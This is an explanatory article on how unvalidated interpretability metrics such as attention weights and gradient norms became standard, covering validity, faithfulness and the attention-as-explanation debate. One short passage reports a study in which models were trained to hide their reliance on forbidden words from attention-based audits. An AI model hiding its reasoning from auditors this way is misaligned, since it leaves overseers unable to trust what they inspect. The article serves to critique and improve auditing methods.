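# How unvalidated metrics become standard in interpretability research

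## What is an interpretability metric, and when is it valid?

An interpretability metric is a number that someone computes from a model, or from an explanation of a model, and treats as a fact about how the model works. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Nobody writes down the rules the network ends up following, so researchers try to recover them by asking questions such as which words in a text drove a prediction, or what a given part of the network responds to. Metrics let them use a computer to answer these questions for thousands of inputs and compare the results.

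Several interpretability metrics entered software libraries, tutorials and benchmarks before anyone had tested whether they measured what researchers took them to measure. The few terms needed to judge these metrics come partly from machine learning and partly from the social sciences, where researchers have long tried to measure things they cannot observe directly.

### A classifier reading a review

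A sentiment classifier might read the four-word film review "Thin plot, superb acting" and output the probability that the review is positive. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Punctuation marks are also tokens, but this example ignores them. Each token has an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that the model uses in place of the token in all later calculations.

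From there the numbers pass through layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, puts the sum through a fixed function and passes on the result, which is called its activation on this input. Individual neurons do not typically correspond to clean concepts, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), so a neuron may not stand for one thing, such as praise of actors.

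Many language models also use attention, including all transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard design for large language models. Attention combines information from different positions in the text by taking a weighted average. A position's attention weight is its share of that average, between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1.

The remaining term is the gradient. If one number in the embedding of "superb" changes by a tiny amount, the output changes slightly too, and the ratio of the output's change to the number's change is a derivative. The derivatives for all the numbers in a token's embedding make up that token's gradient. The gradient norm is the length of this vector (the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives).

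### Which word mattered?

A toy classifier shows how these quantities can differ. Each word's embedding has two numbers, but only the first affects the output. It is −1 for "thin", 0 for "plot", 2 for "superb" and 0.5 for "acting". The attention weights are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. A real model computes them from the text, but here they are fixed by position to keep the arithmetic short. The model averages the embeddings with these weights and doubles the first number of the average. The score is 2 × (−0.2 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 1.2, which the logistic function converts to a 77% probability that the review is positive.

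Here are four candidate answers to the question of which word mattered. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its derivative and adds up the products. For the last row, the experimenter deletes one word and rescales the other three attention weights so they add up to 1 again.

| | thin | plot | superb | acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
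| Gradient norm | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gradient times input | −0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Drop in score when the word is missing | −0.8 | −0.13 | 1.2 | −0.13 |

The most important word is "acting" in the first two rows and "superb" in the other two. In the last row, "acting" counts slightly against the positive verdict because it is less positive than the average it is part of, so removing it raises the score. The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the rows don't all measure the same thing. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes two of the measures. The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to changes in a word's embedding, while gradient times input estimates how much the word itself contributes to this prediction. The output can be very sensitive to changes in a word's embedding even when that word contributes little.

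The same thing happens in real models. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used four common methods to rank the tokens in a film review by their importance to a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a transformer. The gradient norm put the token "eastwood" at the top. Gradient times input put it at the bottom, as did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the text with words masked out. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, put it in the middle. A developer who suspected the classifier of reacting to actors' names could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method chosen. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they often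 disagreed and that practitioners had no principled way to resolve the disagreements.

### Operationalization

Going from "mattered" to one row of the table is an operationalization, which means choosing a computable quantity to stand for a concept. The term comes from the quantitative social sciences, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought it to computer scientists in *Measurement and Fairness*. Their example is socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe directly, so a researcher might use income in its place. Income is a reasonable start, but it understates the status of an artist with a large fortune and hardly any salary. Every operationalization relies on assumptions of this sort, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that researchers tend to treat the concept and the number as the same thing, which makes the assumptions hard to see.

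An ad hoc metric is a way of measuring a concept that someone chose for convenience, without first testing whether it tracks the concept. Attention is an obvious candidate. Bastings and Filippova point out that it gives one weight per token and is easy to extract, but that papers often leave unclear what goal the weights should serve as an explanation. An ad hoc metric is not necessarily wrong, since early instruments are usually rough and some turn out to work.

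A metric is entrenched once people use it by default and authors have to justify leaving it out rather than including it. One sign of entrenchment is that an interpretation of the metric has become part of its definition. For example, an undated entry in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines attention as a mechanism that "indicates the importance of a particular word or part of a word". A student who learns the term this way has no reason to suspect that the link between attention and importance is an inference.

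### Reliability and validity

A metric is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when irrelevant conditions change, and valid to the degree that it measures what people say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach quote a shorter version, in which reliability is the question "can it be repeated?" and validity is the question "is it right?"

Their simplest illustration is height. The *n*th measurement of a person is *ĥₙ* = *h* + *εₙ*, where *h* is the true height and *εₙ* is a random error that averages out to zero, so the mean of many measurements approaches *h*. If the person keeps their shoes on, each measurement becomes *h* + *b* + *εₙ*, where *b* is the thickness of the soles, and the mean approaches *h* + *b*. More measurements reduce the random error in the mean but do not change *b*. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes the same distinction in general terms, treating random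 errors as a matter of reliability and systematic errors as a matter of validity.

A measure can be unreliable, or it can be reliable but invalid. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching quality scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching does not change that fast, so the score was unreliable, and people could tell without a theory of good teaching. Invalidity is harder to spot when a measure is reliable. American health systems chose patients for extra care using models that predicted future medical costs, on the assumption that cost tracks need. Hospitals can record costs very consistently, but Black patients had different past costs from white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care. In one model that outside researchers analyzed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Repeating the calculation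 would not have exposed the problem, because it would have produced the same list.

Interpretability metrics are especially prone to this second failure because a basic kind of repeatability is automatic. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) observes that researchers can read everything inside a network exactly and reproduce their experiments perfectly. If the toy classifier processes the same review a thousand times, "acting" gets an attention weight of 0.4 every time. This repeatability is not evidence that 0.4 measures importance. It doesn't fully establish reliability either, because that also requires the conclusion to hold for a different sample of reviews.

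Probes show the gap in a less artificial setting. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a model's activations. High accuracy can be entirely repeatable, and it establishes that the information is present. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it leaves open whether the model uses that information to produce its output. Probe accuracy is therefore a fairly valid measure of whether the information is present and a doubtful measure of whether the model uses it, and the number looks the same in both cases. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also notes that a faulty measurement tends to return a plausible number rather than an error message.

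### Faithfulness and plausibility

Metrics for model explanations are most often meant to measure faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. It contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

A picture that highlights "superb" in the review is plausible, since most readers would have chosen that word. It is faithful only if the classifier relied on that word. Some classifiers for film reviews have learned to ignore most of the text when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10", so highlighting an adjective in such a review would misrepresent how the model made its prediction. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) identifies false but convincing explanations as the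 main danger, because they lead people to trust a model without grounds.

Two natural ways of checking an explanation fail for this reason. One is to ask people whether it looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Comparing highlights with words that human annotators marked as important has the same problem, since it rewards agreement with what the model *should* have used. The other way is to test whether people perform better with the explanation than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights contain no information about which words the model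 relied on.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and if one counterexample were enough to refute a method, every method would be refuted. They ask instead how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Jacobs and Wallach likewise call validity in general a matter of degree. A single result is therefore not enough to reject a metric or to justify using it everywhere.

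### The missing right answer

Most interpretability metrics cannot be checked against a known answer, as a thermometer can be checked against melting ice, because the true explanation of a trained network's behaviour is usually unknown. Finding that explanation is the purpose of the research. Every weight is open to inspection, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the situation as complete knowledge of the parts without an understanding of the system. They add that matching the model's outputs is not enough, since two procedures can produce the same outputs through entirely different steps.

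Sometimes the data can't distinguish between even two simple interpretations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model with a neuron that pushes it toward the Spanish masculine article "el". In the toy training text, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" therefore fit equally well, though only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Any metric that scores interpretations on that text must score both the same.

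Researchers have devised metrics for faithfulness, most of which delete words and measure how the output changes. These metrics are also operationalizations, and they can contradict each other. Suppose a classifier gives a blank review a 50% chance of being positive. Adding "superb", "brilliant" or both raises the chance by 30 points, and adding "likeable" raises it by 10, so a review containing all three words gets 90%. A metric that deletes one word and measures the drop ranks "likeable" above "superb", because deleting "likeable" lowers the score to 80% while deleting "superb" leaves it at 90%. A metric that deletes every other word ranks "superb" higher, because it scores 80% alone and "likeable" scores 60%.

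- Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the chosen word remains, and a smaller fall is better. "Superb" alone gives 80%, a fall of 10 points. "Likeable" alone gives 60%, a fall of 30. "Superb" wins.
- Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the chosen word disappears, and a larger fall is better. Without "superb" nothing changes, because "brilliant" is still there. Without "likeable" the output falls by 10 points. "Likeable" wins.

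*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between these two scores, and between each of them and a third, infidelity, which measures how well the importance scores predict the effect of small disturbances to the input. The paper argues that the three scores test different claims. Highlighting a word may mean that the prediction depends on the word, or that the word would have been enough to produce the prediction. "Faithful" is therefore not fully specified until someone says which claim is meant, and choosing a score amounts to choosing the claim.

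That view is more forgiving than the tradition in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026), where systematic disagreement between accepted procedures is a sign that the measurement has failed. The two views can be reconciled. If two metrics test different claims, both may be valid and their disagreement is harmless. But if their users present both as measures of the same thing, at least one group of users is wrong. Agreement between two unvalidated metrics is also weak evidence of validity, because both may share an error. In the toy classifier, attention and the gradient norm agree perfectly because one is twice the other.

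The remaining evidence for a metric's validity is indirect. In a randomized control, researchers apply the metric to a network with random weights, where there is nothing to find, and check whether it still produces a finding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recorded apparent traces of sentiment in a BERT with random weights. Researchers can also plant ground truth by building a model or dataset so that the right answer is known from the start. Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews in which invented tokens determined the label. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 partly artificial circuits (sets of components that together carry out a task) with labels for what the components do. Finally, researchers can predict the effects of interventions. For Hu and colleagues,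 this means stating beforehand which quantities inside the model should change when a component is altered and which should stay the same.

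## How did attention weights come to be read as explanations?

Attention began as a way to improve machine translation. Earlier neural translation models compressed each source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word instead. For each word of the translation, their model computes a weighted average *cᵢ* = Σⱼ *αᵢⱼhⱼ*, where *hⱼ* is the vector for source word *j* and *αᵢⱼ* is its attention weight for output word *i*. On English-to-French news text, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 17.82 to 26.75.

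The weights were also easy to plot. Bahdanau and colleagues drew them as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other and brighter squares for larger weights. Most of the bright squares lie near the diagonal because the two languages mostly share a word order. Where the order differs, the bright squares leave the diagonal. For example, the French "zone" lines up with "Area" in "European Economic Area", which comes two words later in the English. The paper included four of these grids, three for randomly selected sentences, and reported that the alignments agreed well with intuition.

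That was a plausibility check, but the paper also described the grids as showing which source positions the model "considered more important". Each weight applies to a vector *hⱼ*, not to the word at position *j*. A recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and carries a running state, produced these vectors by reading the sentence in both directions. According to the paper, each vector contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around position *j*. A large weight on *hⱼ* therefore does not establish that word *j* supplied the information.

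In translation, the weights could at least be compared with human judgments of which words in two sentences correspond. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) printed its grids of attention weights next to one such reference alignment. Nothing similar exists for a sentiment classifier, where the question is which words the model relied on.

### From printed grids to a software option

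*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, in which each layer has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights. The paper includes pictures of these weights and describes two of the heads as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means identifying what a word like "its" refers to. Llion Jones, one of the paper's authors, built an interactive viewer for the weights, and it became part of Google's Tensor2Tensor library. Other viewers followed, such as *Seq2Seq-Vis* (2018), a debugging tool that draws the attention weights in a translation model as lines between words and hides the weakest quarter to reduce clutter.

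Few people checked what users could conclude from attention visualizations. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) observed that attention is naturally suited to visualization, and it listed as exceptions the studies that had asked people to evaluate visualizations. Even those studies mostly provide evidence about plausibility rather than faithfulness.

BertViz brought the pictures to a much larger audience. Jesse Vig, then at the Palo Alto Research Center, built it by extending Jones's viewer to BERT and GPT-2, a text-generating model from OpenAI. The BertViz repository dates from December 16, 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Vig promoted the tool in popular tutorials, including *Deconstructing BERT* (2019) and *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2* (2019), which the website KDnuggets republished in February and March.

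BertViz needed very little code because the Hugging Face library, a standard source of pretrained language models, already returned attention weights on request. The sample code on BertViz's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, loads a model with the option `output_attentions=True`, runs a sentence through it and passes the result to the viewer. Other internal quantities take more work to obtain. For example, an attention head computes each weight by matching a "query" vector at one position with a "key" vector at another, but the library returns neither. BertViz can therefore show how a head computes its weights only for three models whose code Vig modified.

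BertViz also left out the value vectors, which the attention weights multiply. Vig listed them as future work in both 2019 papers on the tool. They turned out to be a large part of the information missing from the weights alone.

### The first large test

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) appeared in February 2019, about two months after the BertViz repository, but attention had by then been in use for more than four years. Jain and Wallace knew of no earlier formal evaluation of the assumption that heavily weighted words are responsible for the output. They added that one of them had presented attention as a source of interpretability in 2016.

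Their main models were recurrent classifiers with one attention layer, trained on ten datasets covering text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. They first tested whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other measures. One was a gradient score, which amounts to the absolute value of gradient times input with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the change in output when a word is removed.

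Jain and Wallace compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The table gives the mean τ between attention and each measure for four of the tasks. For tasks with two classes, the figures cover the class coded 0.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model | Gradient, model without mixing |
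|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on just over two thirds of word pairs, compared with half for random rankings. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before attention combines them. Part of the higher agreement there is built in, because with attention weights held fixed and no mixing between words, each word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. Leave-one-out scores don't contain this factor, but their agreement with attention was also higher in the simpler model, by about 0.375 on average. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the recurrent network spreads information across positions before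 the attention step.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither gradient nor leave-one-out scores are ground truth. They also conceded that a long tail of irrelevant words could add noise and lower τ, the rank correlation they used. But the same noise should have affected the correlation between gradient and leave-one-out scores, and those two generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

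The second experiment changed only the model's attention weights. In one version, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In the other, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value in classification tasks. In their example, a negative film review, the model put most weight on "waste". Moving the weight to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01, and random shuffling changed it by a median of 0.006.

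The toy classifier from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its original weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 on "thin", "plot", "superb" and "acting" gave a score of 1.2. Weights of 0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 give the same score, since 2 × (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2) = 1.2. A heatmap of the new weights would make "plot" look like the main reason for the verdict, although "plot" contributes nothing to the score.

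Alternative weights often left the output unchanged, but not always. When a model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the output. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few highly indicative words in those records, which had to be present and receive enough weight for the model to predict diabetes.

### A lower bar

Jain and Wallace may have asked too much of attention by expecting it to explain the whole path from words to output. Working independently, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?* against what they called the lowest standard it might be expected to meet. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the decision, ignoring earlier parts of the model. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the predicted class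 changed.

Removing the largest attention weight almost always affected the output more than removing a random one. However, in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision in the main recurrent models, so Serrano and Smith removed weights one after another until it did change. A good ranking should need few removals. Removing the largest weights first was often faster than a random order, but ranking weights by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight was usually faster still. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between neighbouring positions), documents where the gradient order was faster than the attention order outnumbered those where it was slower by at least 1.6 to 1.

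That gradient may have done better because it depends on the vector that the weight multiplies. In models without an encoder, though, attention matched or beat the gradient. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance, a milder claim than the other paper's title.

### Attention is not not explanation

In August 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter challenged Jain and Wallace's second experiment in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing, but they argued that a model computes its attention weights with a component learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to match a single output, and it is not surprising that it found a solution.

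Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models whose attention weights were all equal. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the model finds. Equal weights lowered F1 only from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. The loss was larger for diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. If a model does just as well without attention, unchanged predictions after shuffling are little evidence of whether attention can explain anything, so they dropped the two news datasets. The result is also a problem for anyone who had shown heatmaps from such a classifier, since its attention weights barely affected its performance.

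As a second check, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured ordinary variation by retraining the same model from eight random starting points and comparing the weights. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed considerably between runs even though nobody had tried to manipulate them. Jain and Wallace had not reported this baseline variation. It makes their altered weights look less extreme, but it also means that a heatmap for these patients depends partly on the random seed.

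Wiegreffe and Pinter then built a fairer adversary. They trained a complete second model, with one set of parameters for all texts, to give the same predictions as the first while computing different attention weights. Training minimized the difference between the two models' predictions minus *λ* times the divergence between their attention weights, so a larger *λ* pushed the weights further apart. This again produced adversaries. On film reviews, one reached an F1 of 0.906 with a divergence of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Pushing the divergence to 0.691 still left F1 at 0.888, but a similar push on the diabetes task cut F1 to 0.645. How easily the weights can change without affecting performance therefore depends on the task, and Wiegreffe and Pinter judged that the earlier method had considerably exaggerated it.

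Their last test asked whether the adversary's weights were as useful as the originals. They trained a small network that sees each word in isolation and forced it to combine the words using weights from elsewhere. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
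| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the small network more than weights it learned for itself, and the adversary's weights usually did much worse. So the original weights carry information about which words predict the label. This doesn't establish faithfulness, because this particular model may not have relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the weights as capturing a kind of word importance that does not depend on the model, and a person's list of telling words might pass the same test.

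Whether attention counts as explanation depends on what an explanation has to do. If it only needs to give people a plausible account of the decision, it doesn't matter that other accounts exist, and the right test is to ask people. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output, which is a question about faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the adversaries they found should make anyone looking for a single faithful account cautious. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, and neither provides evidence that a heatmap can be trusted as faithful without a further check.

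Bastings and Filippova describe two later results with different implications. Translation models get substantially worse with equal attention weights, while random weights barely affect text classifiers. Most of the debate was about classifiers, so its conclusions may not apply to tasks where attention is essential. The second result is more worrying for auditors. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to put little weight on a list of forbidden words while still demonstrably relying on them. An auditor who looked only at the weights would have wrongly concluded that the models didn't rely on those words.

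### What the weight leaves out

The arithmetic of attention explains much of this. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head at position *i* as

*yᵢ* = Σⱼ *αᵢⱼ f*(*xⱼ*),

where *xⱼ* is the vector at position *j* and *f* is a transformation that the head has learned. The head adds up the products *αᵢⱼ f*(*xⱼ*), so a position's contribution depends on the weight and on the transformed vector. An attention plot shows only the weight.

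Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. The contributions have lengths 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The attention plot shows the first position nine times as strongly as the second, but the second contributes more than five times as much as the first. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector also puts "superb" ahead of "acting" in the toy classifier.

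Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the length of *f*(*x*) varies in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a typical head, the standard deviation was 22% of the mean, so for most words the weight and the contribution differ moderately. The large discrepancies were in punctuation and in the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. Earlier studies had found that BERT puts very large weights on the separator, and that changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors given these large weights are short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

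A head that puts a large weight on the separator therefore collects almost no information. The weights have to add up to 1, so the head must put them somewhere even when there is nothing useful to collect. Vig had noticed something similar in GPT-2, where many heads put all their weight on the first token. He guessed that this happens when the pattern a head detects is absent.

Multiplying by the length also partly rehabilitated the original use of attention. Kobayashi and colleagues compared word alignments from a German-to-English transformer with a human reference. In the best layer, the error rate was 47.7 using weights alone and 41.4 using weighted lengths. Taking the weights from the step after the model produces a word, when it reads that word back in, helped even more. The error fell to 29.8 for weights alone and 25.0 for weighted lengths. The latter is lower than the 28.4 of fast_align,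 a standard alignment program, but higher than the 21.0 of the older GIZA++. The model had contained these alignments, but the way earlier researchers extracted them made them look noisy.

Weighted lengths measure what enters a head's output better than attention weights do, but they describe only one step of the computation, so they don't measure which words caused the prediction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may not use the head's output. The vectors may also contain information from other words by the time they reach the head, a problem that Bahdanau's plots had too.

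### BertViz's own caveat

Vig quickly incorporated the criticism. In April, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) still said that attention can help interpret a model's decisions, and cited Jain and Wallace only in its plans for future work. By June, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) was warning in its introduction that attention's value for explaining individual predictions "may be limited".

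The software's documentation was slower to include a warning. An old copy of its front page on GitHub, which cites the June paper, has none. A later version on PyPI adds a section on attention as explanation, with the caveat that visualizing the weights shows one mechanism in the model but "does not necessarily provide a direct explanation for model predictions". The current version keeps this caveat and suggests saliency methods for anyone who wants to know how the input affects the output. It names two other tools that provide them, the Language Interpretability Toolkit and Ecco. That advice links to Bastings and Filippova's paper, so it must date from October 2020 or later.

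Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should use attention when saliency methods, which score each part of the input by its importance to the output, already exist. They observed that most papers on attention as explanation aim to find the words that matter most to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods address that question directly and usually follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one point along the way. They added that convenience is a poor reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the model. They also found it ironic that researchers tested attention against gradient scores when they could have used those scores as the explanation.

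This shows that attention is a poor choice for this purpose, but not that the alternatives are valid. Bastings and Filippova did not endorse a particular saliency method and noted that some give unreliable results. Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out that the gradient norm can have the same flaw as the attention weight, because it too can fail to reflect the size of what it multiplies.

### What survives

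Researchers continued to read attention weights as explanations despite the warnings. *AttViz* (2020) introduced another attention viewer more than a year after Jain and Wallace's paper. It compares the viewer with three rival tools on features such as programming language, interactivity and types of view, but not on whether the weights explain anything. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls attention weights "a direct indication" of what is most important to a model, but immediately afterwards reports the dispute over that claim. Another survey, *Attention, please!* (2021), says that similar weights produce different outputs, which reverses one of Jain and Wallace's results. By contrast, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports their two negative findings accurately.

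BertViz has kept gaining stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), from 7,356 in April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, to 8,073 in late May 2026, according to Gitpedia's *BertViz* page. Stars measure interest but don't show what people use the tool for, so they are weak evidence that anyone still reads the weights as explanations. Some recent research has turned to plausibility, which Wiegreffe and Pinter thought needed human judges. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) examines it in recurrent models that decide whether one sentence follows from another.

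Some narrower uses of attention weights do not depend on the disputed inference. The safest is to describe which tokens a head attends to. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows a head in GPT-2 that attends mainly to the previous token. The weights are the right evidence for that claim because it is about the weights themselves. Showing that the head *moves information* from the previous token also requires examining the value vectors, and showing that the model uses this information requires an intervention, such as disabling the head and checking whether the output changes.

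Bastings and Filippova likewise thought it legitimate to study the role of attention inside a model, and pointed to studies that had identified distinct functions for individual heads. They also left room for using attention for purposes other than explaining predictions. In one study, people finished a task faster when the highlights they saw came from attention trained with human guidance than when the highlights were random. A developer who uses such highlights in a product can test whether they save time without claiming that they show why the model made its prediction.

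## How did the gradient norm become a standard importance score?

Bastings and Filippova preferred saliency methods to attention for finding the important words, but these methods also involve choices that researchers made for convenience. The simplest one comes from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a network's score for a class, such as a breed of dog. They started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, and took the size of the weight as the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any particular image *I*₀:

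*S*(*I*) ≈ *wᵀI* + *b*,

where *S* is the class score, *b* is a constant and *w* contains the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel value at *I*₀. Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute values of these derivatives as importance scores. One backward pass through the network computes all of them.

Sensitivity and contribution already differ in the linear model. A pixel with a weight of 10 and a value of 0 adds nothing to the score for this image, but changing it would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues described their maps as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, which is sensitivity. They expected those pixels to lie on the object.

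They tested this in the 2013 ImageNet contest by using the maps to draw boxes around objects. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own fully supervised entry the year before. This was a good result for a network that had learned only from image labels. It is evidence that the maps locate objects, but not that they show what the network relied on. A network might recognize a boat partly by the water around it. Later researchers tested image maps more directly by randomizing the network's weights.

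### Reducing a vector to a number

Each pixel in a colour image has three values, so it has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value and gave no reason. The choice matters more for text, because the standard version of BERT represents each token with 768 numbers, and researchers have to reduce 768 derivatives to one score.

Suppose a token has the gradient (3, −4) and the embedding (4, 3). Here are five ways to score it:

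| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | the larger of 3 and 4 | 4 |
| L1 norm | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| L2 norm | √(3² + 4²) | 5 |
| Mean | (3 − 4) / 2 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 3 × 4 + (−4) × 3 | 0 |

The L2 norm, the same gradient norm as in the toy classifier, measures sensitivity. If the embedding moves a small distance *δ* in any direction, the output changes by at most about 5*δ*. The change is largest when the embedding moves along the gradient. For example, a step of length 0.1 in that direction adds (0.06, −0.08) to the embedding and changes the output by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5.

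Gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. It is a signed, local estimate of the embedding's contribution, meaning how much the output changes between an embedding of all zeros and the actual one. Here the estimate is zero. Shrinking the embedding by 1% changes it by (−0.04, −0.03), and these changes affect the output by −0.12 and +0.12, which cancel out. The estimate is local because the derivatives describe the model only near the current embedding, which may be far from zero.

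The L1 norm also measures sensitivity, and it usually gives a similar ranking to the L2 norm, though not always. A gradient of (5, 0) has a larger L2 norm than (3, 3), 5 versus 4.2, but a smaller L1 norm, 5 versus 6. The mean is harder to justify. It is proportional to the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same small amount, and there is no particular reason to care about that change. Large derivatives with opposite signs also cancel, so a gradient of (100, −100) has a mean of 0.

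Researchers working on text used several ways to reduce a gradient to a single score. Bastings and colleagues list a 2016 paper that used the L1 norm or the mean absolute value, papers from 2018 and 2019 that used the L2 norm, and one from 2021 that used the mean. Gradient times input started as a way to make image maps sharper, according to an account quoted in the software group DEEL's *Gradient ⊙ Input* documentation. A sharper map is not necessarily more faithful to the model.

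### Different scores under one name

Software libraries made the choice for many of their users. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) presented a toolkit for explaining the predictions of language models built with the AllenNLP library. Developers could get explanations of a new model by changing one line of code if it performed a task the toolkit already covered. The paper describes three saliency methods, all of which reduce each token's gradient with the L2 norm, but it doesn't give a reason for this or compare alternatives. One of the three is integrated gradients. The version that Bastings and colleagues use ends with a dot product, so its scores have a sign, which taking the L2 norm removes. AllenNLP's *simple_gradient* documentation page doesn't mention the norm and describes the output only as gradients "normalized and sanitized".

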